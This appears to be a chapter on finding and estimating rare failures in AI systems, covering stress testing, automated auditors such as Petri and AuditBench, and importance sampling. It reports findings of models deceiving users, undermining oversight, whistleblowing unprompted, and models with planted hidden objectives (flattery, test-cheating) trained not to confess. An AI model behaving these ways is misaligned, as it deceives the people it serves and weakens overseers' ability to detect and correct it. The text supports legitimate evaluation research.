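Combinatorial testing selects the combinations systematically. In its simplest form, pairwise testing, every value of each condition appears with every value of each other condition in at least one test. Eight conditions with five values each have 700 such pairs. Each test contains 28 of them, and fewer than 50 well-chosen tests can include all 700. These tests will reveal any failure triggered by just one or two particular values, if the failure occurs every time those values appear and the grader notices it.

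Higher-order testing extends the guarantee to combinations of t values, but it takes at least 5ᵗ tests. That minimum is 625 tests for combinations of four values and 15,625 for combinations of six. Covering combinations of eight requires all 390,625 possible tests. If a failure needs eight specific values, a pairwise suite of 50 tests has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including that combination.

The guarantee also covers only the conditions and values on the tester's list. If nobody thought of line breaks in folder names, no combination will contain one. The suite is also poor at catching rare outputs unless the tester samples many answers to each combination. Because the suite doesn't follow the proportions of real use, the share of tests that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in real use.

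Kim and colleagues describe an alternative to the handwritten list, called input domain coverage. A second neural network compresses each input into a few numerical features, and the tester checks which combinations of those features the tests include. The researchers note that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. But a detail that the second network discards, such as a line break, would go untested.

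### Random testing against partition testing

Partition testing means dividing inputs into classes and testing each class. Random testing draws from all inputs without regard to class. Most software engineers once assumed that partition testing must be better because it covers every class.

Duran and Ntafos challenged this in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984). Their simulations suggested that random testing could often be more effective for the same effort, since random tests are easier to produce and a tester can run more of them. Hamlet and Taylor reexamined the question in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). They also found that partitions usually added little, but helped more when testers drew them narrowly around expected faults, so that a test in the right partition had a good chance of failing.

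The reason is in the formulas. The chance that n random tests show a failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as before. If class i has failure rate pᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, the chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ · (1 − p₂)^n₂ · …

When all the rates are small, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of the products nᵢpᵢ. If the tester gives each class a number of tests in proportion to its share of real use, S equals np, as in random testing, so the division into classes gains almost nothing.

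For the example agent with the line-break fault, 100,000 tests give these results:

| How the tester chooses 100,000 tasks | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| At random from all tasks | 63% |
| 1,000 from each of 100 equally common types, with all failures in one type | 63% |
| 50,000 from each of two types, with all failures in the type that makes up 90% of use | 43% |
| 99,999 with ordinary folder names and 1 with a line break | 100% |

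In the second row, the type that contains the failures has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and gets 1,000 tests, so the tester can expect one failure, the same as with random draws. The partition in the third row does worse than random draws because half the tests go to a type of task that makes up a tenth of use and never fails. Only the last partition isolates the inputs that fail, so a single test of that type is enough to find a failure.

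A tester who suspects one type of task can still improve the odds of finding failures without knowing the exact trigger. If they gave half of the 100,000 tests to the faulty type in the second row, they could expect 50 failures instead of one. This depends on guessing correctly where the failures are, and a test suite with hundreds of neat categories may not be based on any such guess.

### Models with equal scores and different failures

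Developers usually choose between versions of a model by their average scores on held-out data, which they take from the same source as the training data and set aside before training. Rare failures barely change these averages. If two versions of the example agent differed only in the line-break fault, their expected accuracy would differ by 0.001 percentage points.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting values, can affect which of these models a developer gets. The models may behave differently in conditions that the held-out data doesn't test.

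D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple epidemic simulation. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs of values fit the early data but imply different epidemics later. In their simulation, two fits of this kind predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

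To detect underspecification in real systems, the researchers train many versions of a model, changing only a detail that should not matter. They confirm that the versions have nearly equal held-out scores, then compare them on stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. A stress test can compare results for different groups within the test data or use data from a different source. It can also change one feature of an input and check whether the answer changes as it should.

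D'Amour and colleagues applied this method to formulas that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so often that, in the population where researchers measured them, one predicts about as well as another. The researchers made 1,000 formulas by choosing different variants from each such group. All performed similarly on held-out data from a mostly British population. The formulas' performance varied much more on people whom the study labels "non-British", and the British results were a poor guide to which formulas would do well on them. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both populations and 0 would mean no relationship.

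D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. On the standard test, these scored 75.9% with a spread of 0.11 percentage points, which is over a hundred times the effect the line-break fault would have on an agent's score. They found signs of underspecification in every application they studied, including medical imaging and language processing.

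The stress tests measured poor performance under changed conditions, not failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, so they don't show how much rare failures vary between versions. They do show that equal scores don't rule out such differences. A developer who retrains the example agent can't assume that the new version will fail in the same situations as the old one, even if its average score hasn't changed.

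A stress test could expose the line-break fault immediately by giving the agent the same task twice, first with an ordinary folder name and then with a line break in the name. As with combinatorial testing, this works only if someone thinks to try line breaks.

### Estimating what the tests have not shown

Testers can't list the kinds of failure that they haven't thought of, but they can estimate how often those kinds will appear. The Good-Turing estimate does this from the kinds that appeared exactly once. If n random tests include f₁ such kinds, then

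chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a tester reads 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds 30 kinds of failure that each appear exactly once. The chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is about 30/100,000, or 0.03%. At 1,000,000 conversations a day, about 300 would contain a kind of failure the tester has never seen, although many of these may be of the same few kinds.

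The formula works because we can treat each of the 100,000 conversations as if it were the next one, and check whether it shows a kind of failure missing from the other 99,999. Exactly 30 conversations do, because each contains a kind of failure that appeared only once. The next conversation comes from the same source, so it should have about a 30 in 100,000 chance of showing a new kind of failure.

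Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while working on the German Enigma code, according to his colleague I. J. Good. Ecologists use it to estimate how many of the animals in an area belong to species they haven't recorded. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied it to fuzzing, the testing of a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Here a species can be any behaviour the tester can distinguish, such as a path through the code.

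This makes the estimate useful even when no test has failed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes it as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, when testing has found none so far. A first error would be a new kind of result, so the input that exposed it would belong to an undiscovered species, and most undiscovered species are harmless. Suppose the example agent's tester groups 100,000 clean tasks by the sequence of commands the agent used and finds that 500 sequences appeared only once. The estimated chance of a new sequence is 0.5%, so the chance of a damaging action should be no more than about 0.5%.

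That bound is 500 times the agent's true failure rate, and it may not apply at all. An agent that deletes the wrong folder can use the same commands as one that deletes the right folder, with only the name changed, so the new failure would belong to a species the tester has already seen. If the tester counts only failures as species and has seen none, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate. The zero-failure formula is more useful in that case, and gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

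*STADS* also cites a proof that the mean squared error of the estimate is less than 1/n. For 100,000 tests, this means a typical error of less than about 0.3 percentage points, a bound too loose to be useful when the estimate is 0.03%. The count of 30 kinds that appeared only once is a better guide, because chance could easily have made it 20 or 40, so the estimate is probably right to within a factor of two. The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts failures, since splitting one common kind into many narrow ones creates more kinds that appear only once.

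The estimate requires conversations drawn randomly and independently from the population it describes. If the tester runs each of the 100,000 conversations a second time and the same failures recur, every kind now appears at least twice. The estimate drops from 0.03% to zero, although the tester has learned nothing about other conversations. Choosing inputs for their variety raises the estimate instead. A tester who writes 100 prompts to provoke 100 different failures, and succeeds with 60 of them, gets an estimate of 60%. That might describe the chance that the tester's next prompt will provoke a new failure, but it has little to do with how often users will meet one.

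## How do testers search for rare failures?

A tester who only wants to find a failure can choose inputs by any method. Random sampling is usually a poor choice, since the example agent's tester would need about 100,000 random inputs, on average, to see one damaging action. A search instead uses the result of each test to choose the next input.

Most searches are a form of optimisation. The tester picks a score that rises as the system gets closer to failing, tries some inputs, keeps those that score highest and alters them to make new ones. For a self-driving car, the score might be how close the car came to hitting something. For the example agent, it might be the probability the model assigns to a command that would delete something outside the folder named in the task.

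How well the search works depends heavily on the score. Suppose again that the agent deletes a wrong folder only if five conditions hold at once, each of which holds in a tenth of tasks. If each condition raises the score a little, the tester can redraw one condition at a time and keep it when the score goes up. That takes about 10 tries per condition, or 50 in all. If the score changes only when the agent deletes a wrong folder, the tester can't tell when some of the conditions hold, and the search takes 100,000 tries on average, as many as random testing. A poor score can also steer the search towards inputs on which the system comes close to failing but never does.

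### The most likely path to a failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or level off. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The researchers looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

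In a simulator, a searcher can nearly always force some failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, which no self-driving car could avoid. They therefore look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. At each time step t, the simulator is in a state sₜ and draws a disturbance xₜ, such as a pilot's turn or change of climb rate, with probability density p(xₜ | sₜ). Among all sequences that end in a near collision, the search tries to find the one with the largest product

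p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, chooses the disturbances. At each step it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances. At the end it receives a fixed bonus if there was a near collision. If there wasn't, it receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among sequences that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total reward. The penalty guides the search before it has found any failure, because a miss by 600 feet brings a smaller penalty than a miss by 2,000 feet.

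The program builds a tree of possible disturbances. It returns most often to branches that have produced high rewards, but still explores ones it has rarely tried. The researchers couldn't read or reset the internal state of ACAS X, so the program chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the encounter, so developers can study the failure.

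The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random simulation found none. Most of the failures had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to an alert, so the pilot told to climb was now climbing towards the other aircraft. In encounters between three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages and none gained any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

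The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions came from a model of encounters that were likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then looked for the worst manoeuvres in each. Pilots hardly ever make some of these manoeuvres, such as suddenly climbing or diving towards an aircraft they are about to pass. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful, so it overstated the chance of such blunders. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether a near collision was impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search just missed it.

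### Learning from weaker versions

Near misses guided the search for aircraft collisions, but sometimes a tester learns only whether a run failed. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed an early method for such cases in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They tested simulated agents whose task was either to keep a humanoid standing or to drive a car around a track without hitting the walls. After 300,000 training runs, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs. A program learning which starting positions were dangerous from the finished agent alone would have needed far more than 300,000 further runs.

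The researchers instead used failures from earlier in the agents' training, when the agents still fell or crashed often. They trained a neural network on these failures to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the agent's stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

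Predictions that are far too high can still be useful if they correctly rank the starting conditions from safest to most dangerous. Suppose the chance of failure is g(x) · h(θ), where g depends on the starting conditions x and h on the version θ of the agent. The early failures are enough to learn g, which alone determines the ranking. An error in h changes every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

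| Median over five agents | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Reduction in runs | 3,100 times | 198 times |

The saving in time was smaller, because training the predictor took time. Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall. With the predictor, it took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which is about 61 times faster. For driving, the search was 27 times faster.

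Uesato and colleagues also reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This method needed about 10,000 runs to find a failure in the typical humanoid agent, and it found none in one of the five agents. That agent had learned to cope with those exact positions but still fell from others. A developer who retests the example agent only on folders it once deleted by mistake could be falsely reassured in the same way.

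The method works only if later versions fail in similar ways to earlier ones. If the example agent's trouble with line breaks began in the last round of training, earlier versions would provide no examples of it, and the predictor would not have learned to rank such folders as dangerous.

### Failures that only one version has

Retraining can introduce new failures, so developers also look for inputs on which a new version fails and the old one doesn't. Lee and colleagues adapted their search for this by running two simulators on the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. They rewarded the program for causing a near collision in one simulator while keeping the aircraft apart in the other.

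The search started from 2,700 encounters and kept the 10 best sequences for each. Of these 27,000 sequences, 28 ended in a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. A search in the other direction found 39 near collisions that occurred only under TCAS. ACAS X was safer overall, and reduced near collisions by 17% to 54% in large sets of simulated encounters. But it alerts pilots later to avoid unnecessary alarms, and in some of the 28 cases this left them too little time.

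For language models, a tester who can read the word probabilities of both versions can amplify the difference between them. The tester samples each word piece with a probability proportional to

p_new · (p_new / p_old)^α

where α sets the strength of the amplification. A word piece with the same probability in both versions has a ratio of 1, so its weight doesn't change. Suppose that retraining has raised the example agent's chance of naming a wrong folder, at one point in its plan, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. The ratio is 100. With α = 1, the wrong folder appears in about 1 sample in 100, and with α = 2 in about half of them. A few hundred samples can then reveal a change that would otherwise take tens of thousands.

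Amplification doesn't help find faults that both versions share, and it exaggerates harmless changes along with dangerous ones. Users will never interact with the amplified model, so the tester has to check that the new version can produce the failure without amplification.

### Language models that audit other models

Some failures appear only after several turns of conversation or in the middle of a long task. Writing enough of these situations by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use other language models to do it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces an open-source tool that works this way. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the surroundings, including the files and tool results the tested model sees. If one approach is unproductive, the auditor can go back a few turns and try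 another. A judge model scores the finished conversation on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and the researcher reads the conversations with the most worrying scores.

A seed for the example agent might describe an office worker who has run out of disk space and whose colleague keeps unfinished work in the next folder. The auditor would invent the folders, ask the agent to free up space and see what it deletes.

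Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, with five different auditors, which produced 555 conversations per model. Among other things, the models deceived users, undermined oversight and reported apparent wrongdoing by a company to outsiders without being asked. It took follow-up tests to show that some would report a company even for dumping clean water into the ocean, which the documents described as safe. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly playing a role in what looked like a story.

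Petri's scores are not failure rates either, because they depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out a given behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expands the set to 181 seeds, describes that proportion as largely arbitrary. The scores are more useful for comparing models. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool still relies on people to think up scenarios, because models have been poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch.

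Other tools start from a behaviour rather than a situation. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, generates tests for a behaviour the researcher specifies. The research organisation Transluce has used reinforcement learning to train investigator agents to find prompts that bring out a specified behaviour.

The results depend heavily on the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents an auditor that tests software agents while they carry out real actions, and compares it with Petri, whose auditor simulates the results of the agent's actions. On ANCHOR's measure of harm and risk, Petri scored 13.0 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and ANCHOR scored 82.1. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor model made little difference. ANCHOR's developers ran this comparison themselves, but a gap this large suggests that an audit that finds little doesn't prove a model is safe. In *Audit tools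 of the trade* (2026), giving Petri's auditor more information, in the form of a codebase, sometimes made it bring out less of the targeted behaviour. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, which is one reason why *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) runs Petri's audits inside the real programs that coding agents use.

### Following several conversations at once

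Petri's auditor follows one conversation at a time and decides when to backtrack. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, October 2026) instead searches a tree of possible conversations. Its program keeps four conversations going. At each turn, the auditor proposes two messages for each conversation, the tested model answers all eight, and the program keeps the four most promising results. After 12 turns, the tested model has given 96 answers.

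A conversation is promising if it is likely to lead to the behaviour later, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In one version of the method, the value of a conversation s is

V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 · max V(s′)

where r(s) is the judge's score for the latest answer, and the maximum is over the conversations s′ that continue s by one turn. If the judge gives three successive answers 0, 0 and 1, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the two harmless answers get credit for leading to the third. The program can't know these values in advance. It estimates them with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the tested model computes while answering, with weights fitted to earlier audits.

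Jao and Lampinen tried this on 18 behaviours with three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, and recorded the highest judge score in each audit, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method scored 0.30 to 0.34 higher than Petri on the smallest model and 0.22 to 0.24 higher on the other two, using the same amount of text. Much of the gain came from keeping several conversations open, because the method still beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and 0.15 on the others when the program chose the four survivors at random. The probe added another 0.06 to 0.10, about as much as asking a large language model to rank the conversations, which took 288 extra calls per audit.

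Probes fitted to audits of the smallest model worked just as well on the two larger ones, and also helped with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. As in Uesato and colleagues' use of earlier agents, a weaker model provides failures that the stronger one rarely shows. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's service. The method also records only the highest score, so one mistaken judgement can make an audit look successful.

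### Testing the searchers

Researchers can test a searcher by planting a fault and seeing whether the searcher finds it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three of the four teams found it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, turned this into a larger test for automated auditors. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, making up citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, and made a model for each combination, 56 in total. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made 10 guesses at the end of each run, and the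 run succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the tested model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the tested model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of the tested model's answers | 51.6% |
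| Records of Petri audits based on its standard seeds | 30.9% |
| A tool that shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the techniques in the second, third and fourth rows did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

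Other tools misled the investigator. The Petri records helped it find models that defer to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but made it worse at finding models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64 runs, down from 60), because it spent its effort on ideas from the records instead of exploring for itself. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they didn't have.

The investigator did not always guess correctly, even with good evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool that looks for recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity detected the concept of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

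A behaviour with a narrow trigger was especially hard to find by chatting. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this until it had the tool that makes the model write the user's messages. The model then generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

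How a model was trained mattered as much as the choice of tool. The tools had an average success rate of 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from written descriptions. The average fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing, and no tool beat ordinary chat there by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because narrow retraining leaves recognisable traces inside a model. They also trained the models to show their behaviours in fitting situations, so the benchmark includes cases like the agent that fails on line breaks but not cases like the agent that makes a bad plan once in 10,000 identical requests.

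### What a search proves

If the grader is right, a failure found by the search proves that the system can fail in that way, and developers can trace the cause and try to fix it. But it doesn't show how often the failure happens in use. Estimating that rate from the search results requires correcting for how the search selected its inputs.

An empty search is only as informative as the searcher's record on planted failures. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden fault of some kind, and that the searcher finds such faults with probability s. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the fault is there anyway is

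(1 − s) / (2 − s)

With the best AuditBench tool, s is 0.58, so a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to 30%. At the average success rate for the hardest group of models, the chance falls only to 44%. To bring it below 5%, the searcher would have to find about 95% of such faults. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that success rate with 95% confidence would take about 60 planted faults, all of them found, and they would have to be as hard to find as the real ones.

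Repeating the search mostly finds the same behaviours again. The investigator found the animal-welfare behaviour almost every time and the favouritism towards Anthropic staff almost never. Three runs with ordinary chat therefore find less than the 73% of planted behaviours they would find if every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success.

### Estimating how many failure modes remain

When two teams search separately, testers can use the overlap between the failures they found to roughly estimate how many both missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count the marked ones.

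Suppose one team finds 20 of the example agent's failure modes and another finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The first team found 5 of the second team's 15, or a third. If it found a third of all failure modes too, its 20 finds imply a total of 60. In general,

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the number that both found. Here N is 20 · 15 / 5 = 60. The teams have found 30 different failure modes between them, so about 30 remain. This is a rough figure, because chance could easily have made the overlap 3 or 8, which would have given totals of 100 or about 38.

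The formula assumes that a failure mode found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. In practice, some failure modes are so obvious that any team would find them. Suppose 4 of the 5 shared ones were like this. The teams then found 16 and 11 of the harder ones, with 1 in common, so the formula estimates that there are 16 · 11 / 1 = 176 harder ones. Adding the 4 easy ones gives 180, with 150 still unfound instead of 30.

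This error nearly always goes in the same direction. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two teams' chances of finding failure mode i, with averages a and b. The expected overlap is N · (ab + c), where c is the covariance of aᵢ and bᵢ, which is positive if modes that are easy for one team tend to be easy for the other. The estimate then comes out near

N / (1 + c / (ab))

which is smaller than N whenever c is positive. In the example, c is twice ab, so the formula gives a third of the true total, 60 instead of 180. It can overestimate only if the teams tend to find different things, for example because one tests file deletion and the other tests email.

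Two automated auditors with the same underlying model and the same seeds are likely to find the same easy failures and miss the same others, so a large overlap between their findings is weak evidence that few failure modes remain. Teams that use different methods give a better estimate of the total number of failure modes, though they still have to agree on when two findings count as the same one. Even a correct total would not show how often the system fails.

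## How can the probability of a rare failure be estimated?

A search can prove that a system fails in some way, but a developer deciding whether to release the system also needs to know how often it fails. The simplest method is to draw n uses at random and divide the number of failures by n. When the failure rate p is small, the standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is about

1 / √(np)

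Since np is the expected number of failures, the accuracy depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p uses. For the example agent, this means 10 million tasks, or ten days of normal operation. A zero-failure test needs just 300,000 tasks because it only sets an upper limit on the rate.

Two techniques can reduce the number of tests needed. Importance sampling draws from a changed distribution in which failures are common, then reweights the failures to estimate their true probability. Splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. In both, the tester records exactly how the sampling favoured failures, which an ordinary search doesn't do.

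### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of x in the distribution that interests the tester, where x can be an input, an answer or a whole task. Let f(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The tester chooses another distribution Q, called the proposal distribution, and multiplies and divides each term of the failure rate by Q(x):

p = Σ P(x) · f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · f(x)

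The last expression is an average over draws from Q. With n such draws, the estimate is therefore

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

Each failure counts in proportion to its weight w, which is small if the failure is much more common under Q than under P. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, if every failure that can occur under P can also occur under Q.

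The example agent's bad plan appears in 1 of 10,000 answers to a disk-space request. A tester who samples 500 answers can expect 0.05 failures, and 95% of such samples would contain none. Suppose the tester alters the model so that the bad plan appears in 10% of answers, or about 50 of 500. If the alteration makes every version of the bad plan 1,000 times more likely, each failure is given a weight of 0.001 to correct for this, and the estimate is 50 · 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative error is about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 560,000 answers to match that error.

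Real weights vary more. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its word pieces, so small differences between the models compound. If each of 200 word pieces is 5% less likely under the original model than under the altered one, the answer's weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. Two answers that give the same bad plan in different words can have very different weights, and a few answers with large weights may then make up most of the sum. If the standard deviation of the failures' weights is three times their mean, the relative error in the example rises from 13% to 44%.

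The best proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original system. Every weight would then equal p, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires knowing p, so testers approximate the proposal instead. In the cross-entropy method, they start with a rough proposal, look at the failures it produces, shift the proposal towards them and repeat. They can also draw a fraction λ of the samples from the original distribution, which keeps every weight below 1/λ, or below 10 when λ is 0.1.

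### Proposals that miss a kind of failure

Suppose half of the agent's bad plans delete a folder still in use and half delete the user's backups, and each happens in 1 of 20,000 answers. The altered model deletes folders in 10% of its answers but backups in only 1 in a million.

A run of 500 answers will contain about 50 deleted folders and almost certainly no deleted backups. The estimate is then about 1 in 20,000, with a 95% margin from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 16,000. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, well outside the margin, and nothing in the sample shows that half of the failures are missing.

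The formula is still unbiased. About 1 run in 2,000 will include a deleted backup, whose weight of 50 raises that run's estimate to about 10%, a thousand times the true rate. These overestimates balance the other runs, which give half the true rate, but that doesn't help a tester who makes only one run. Drawing a tenth of the answers from the original model prevents such large weights, but more than 99% of runs would still include no deleted backups.

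*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares two methods of estimating failure rates in models that write computer code. Reweighting was the more accurate method for short expressions, where the failures all took one form. For whole functions, where failures took several forms, its estimates were sometimes far off because the altered model didn't always produce every form.

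### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

Importance sampling saves the most samples when failures are concentrated in a small part of the input space. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for such clusters in school mathematics problems. They turned nine problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions, and tested three fairly small models. Each model answered each version several times, and a wrong majority vote counted as a failure.

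The failures clustered around particular numbers. On one template, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came when a recipe's ratio had a 1 for cups of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. On a third, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35.

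The researchers used the cross-entropy method to learn which values to favour, starting with all values equally likely and running for ten rounds. On the template with the troublesome 35, estimates for Gemini then needed 156 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach the same accuracy. For every other pairing of model and template, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and for a few there was almost no reduction.

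Majority voting contributed to these savings. On one template, the saving for Qwen rose from 3.7 times with 4 answers per vote to 16.4 times with 16 answers. Voting removes random errors and leaves the failures that particular inputs reliably cause. The results are therefore relevant to faults like the agent's trouble with line breaks, but much less relevant to its occasional bad plan, which a vote would nearly always correct.

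The estimates also distinguished models that would score the same on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen failed on 0.0614% of problems (about 1 in 1,600) and gpt-oss-20b on 0.0254% (about 1 in 4,000), a 2.4-fold difference. Both were still well short of 99.999% accuracy. To check the estimates' margins of error, Kim, Gu and colleagues repeated each estimate 100 times and compared the results with a reference value from a billion draws. Those draws reused between 16 and 40 stored answers per problem, so the reference value would be too low if a kind of wrong answer was missing from the stored answers.

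### Harmful answers to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers for each of their 313 harmful requests. This took a lot of computation, so they also used importance sampling to build an estimator that needs less.

Its proposal is a version of the same model with altered internal activity that gives harmful answers more often. A stronger alteration produces more failures but makes the weights less even. The researchers limited the unevenness by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities and by switching back to the original model after the first part of the answer. Any word piece generated by the original model has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the weight unchanged. The researchers chose the settings with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.

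With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, with 500 enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They had similar success with questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts, and the advantage was largest where such answers were rarest.

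The check is weaker for rarer failures. A plain count of 10 harmful answers in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000, and a count of one with a proportionally much wider range. The comparison also left out requests that drew no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Some of the published estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far lower than plain sampling could confirm, and nobody has shown that estimates this small are right even to within a factor of ten.

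The estimator made it practical to measure how wording affects the probability of a harmful answer. Another model, Grok-3, rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. The rewordings often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Taking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect. The lower figure is too small to check by plain sampling, but sampling did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers. A tester who measures a tiny probability for one wording of a request therefore learns little about the probability for other wordings.

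### Crashes in simulated traffic

Researchers on self-driving cars have used importance sampling for longer. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues simulated a complete driving system in ordinary highway traffic. They used an adaptive form of importance sampling to shift the traffic towards behaviour that caused accidents, then corrected the probability estimate for the shift. This was 2 to 20 times faster than plain simulation.

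Feng and colleagues reported a much larger speedup in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). Most moments of driving are uneventful, and a program learns nothing about crashes from them. The researchers removed these moments from the training data and used the dangerous ones that remained to teach the surrounding vehicles when to make a hostile manoeuvre. They then tested a real car among simulated vehicles on physical tracks. The evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would allow.

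The speed-up applies only to crashes that can happen in the simulated traffic. If the simulated drivers never run a red light, the estimated crash rate leaves out every crash with a driver who does, and reweighting can't add them.

### Splitting

Splitting suits failures that a system approaches by degrees. The tester needs a score that rises with severity, and sets thresholds that define a series of events, F₁ to F₅, each contained in the one before. The last is the failure itself. Its probability is

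p = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · P(F₃ | F₂) · P(F₄ | F₃) · P(F₅ | F₄)

If each factor is 0.1, p is 1 in 100,000.

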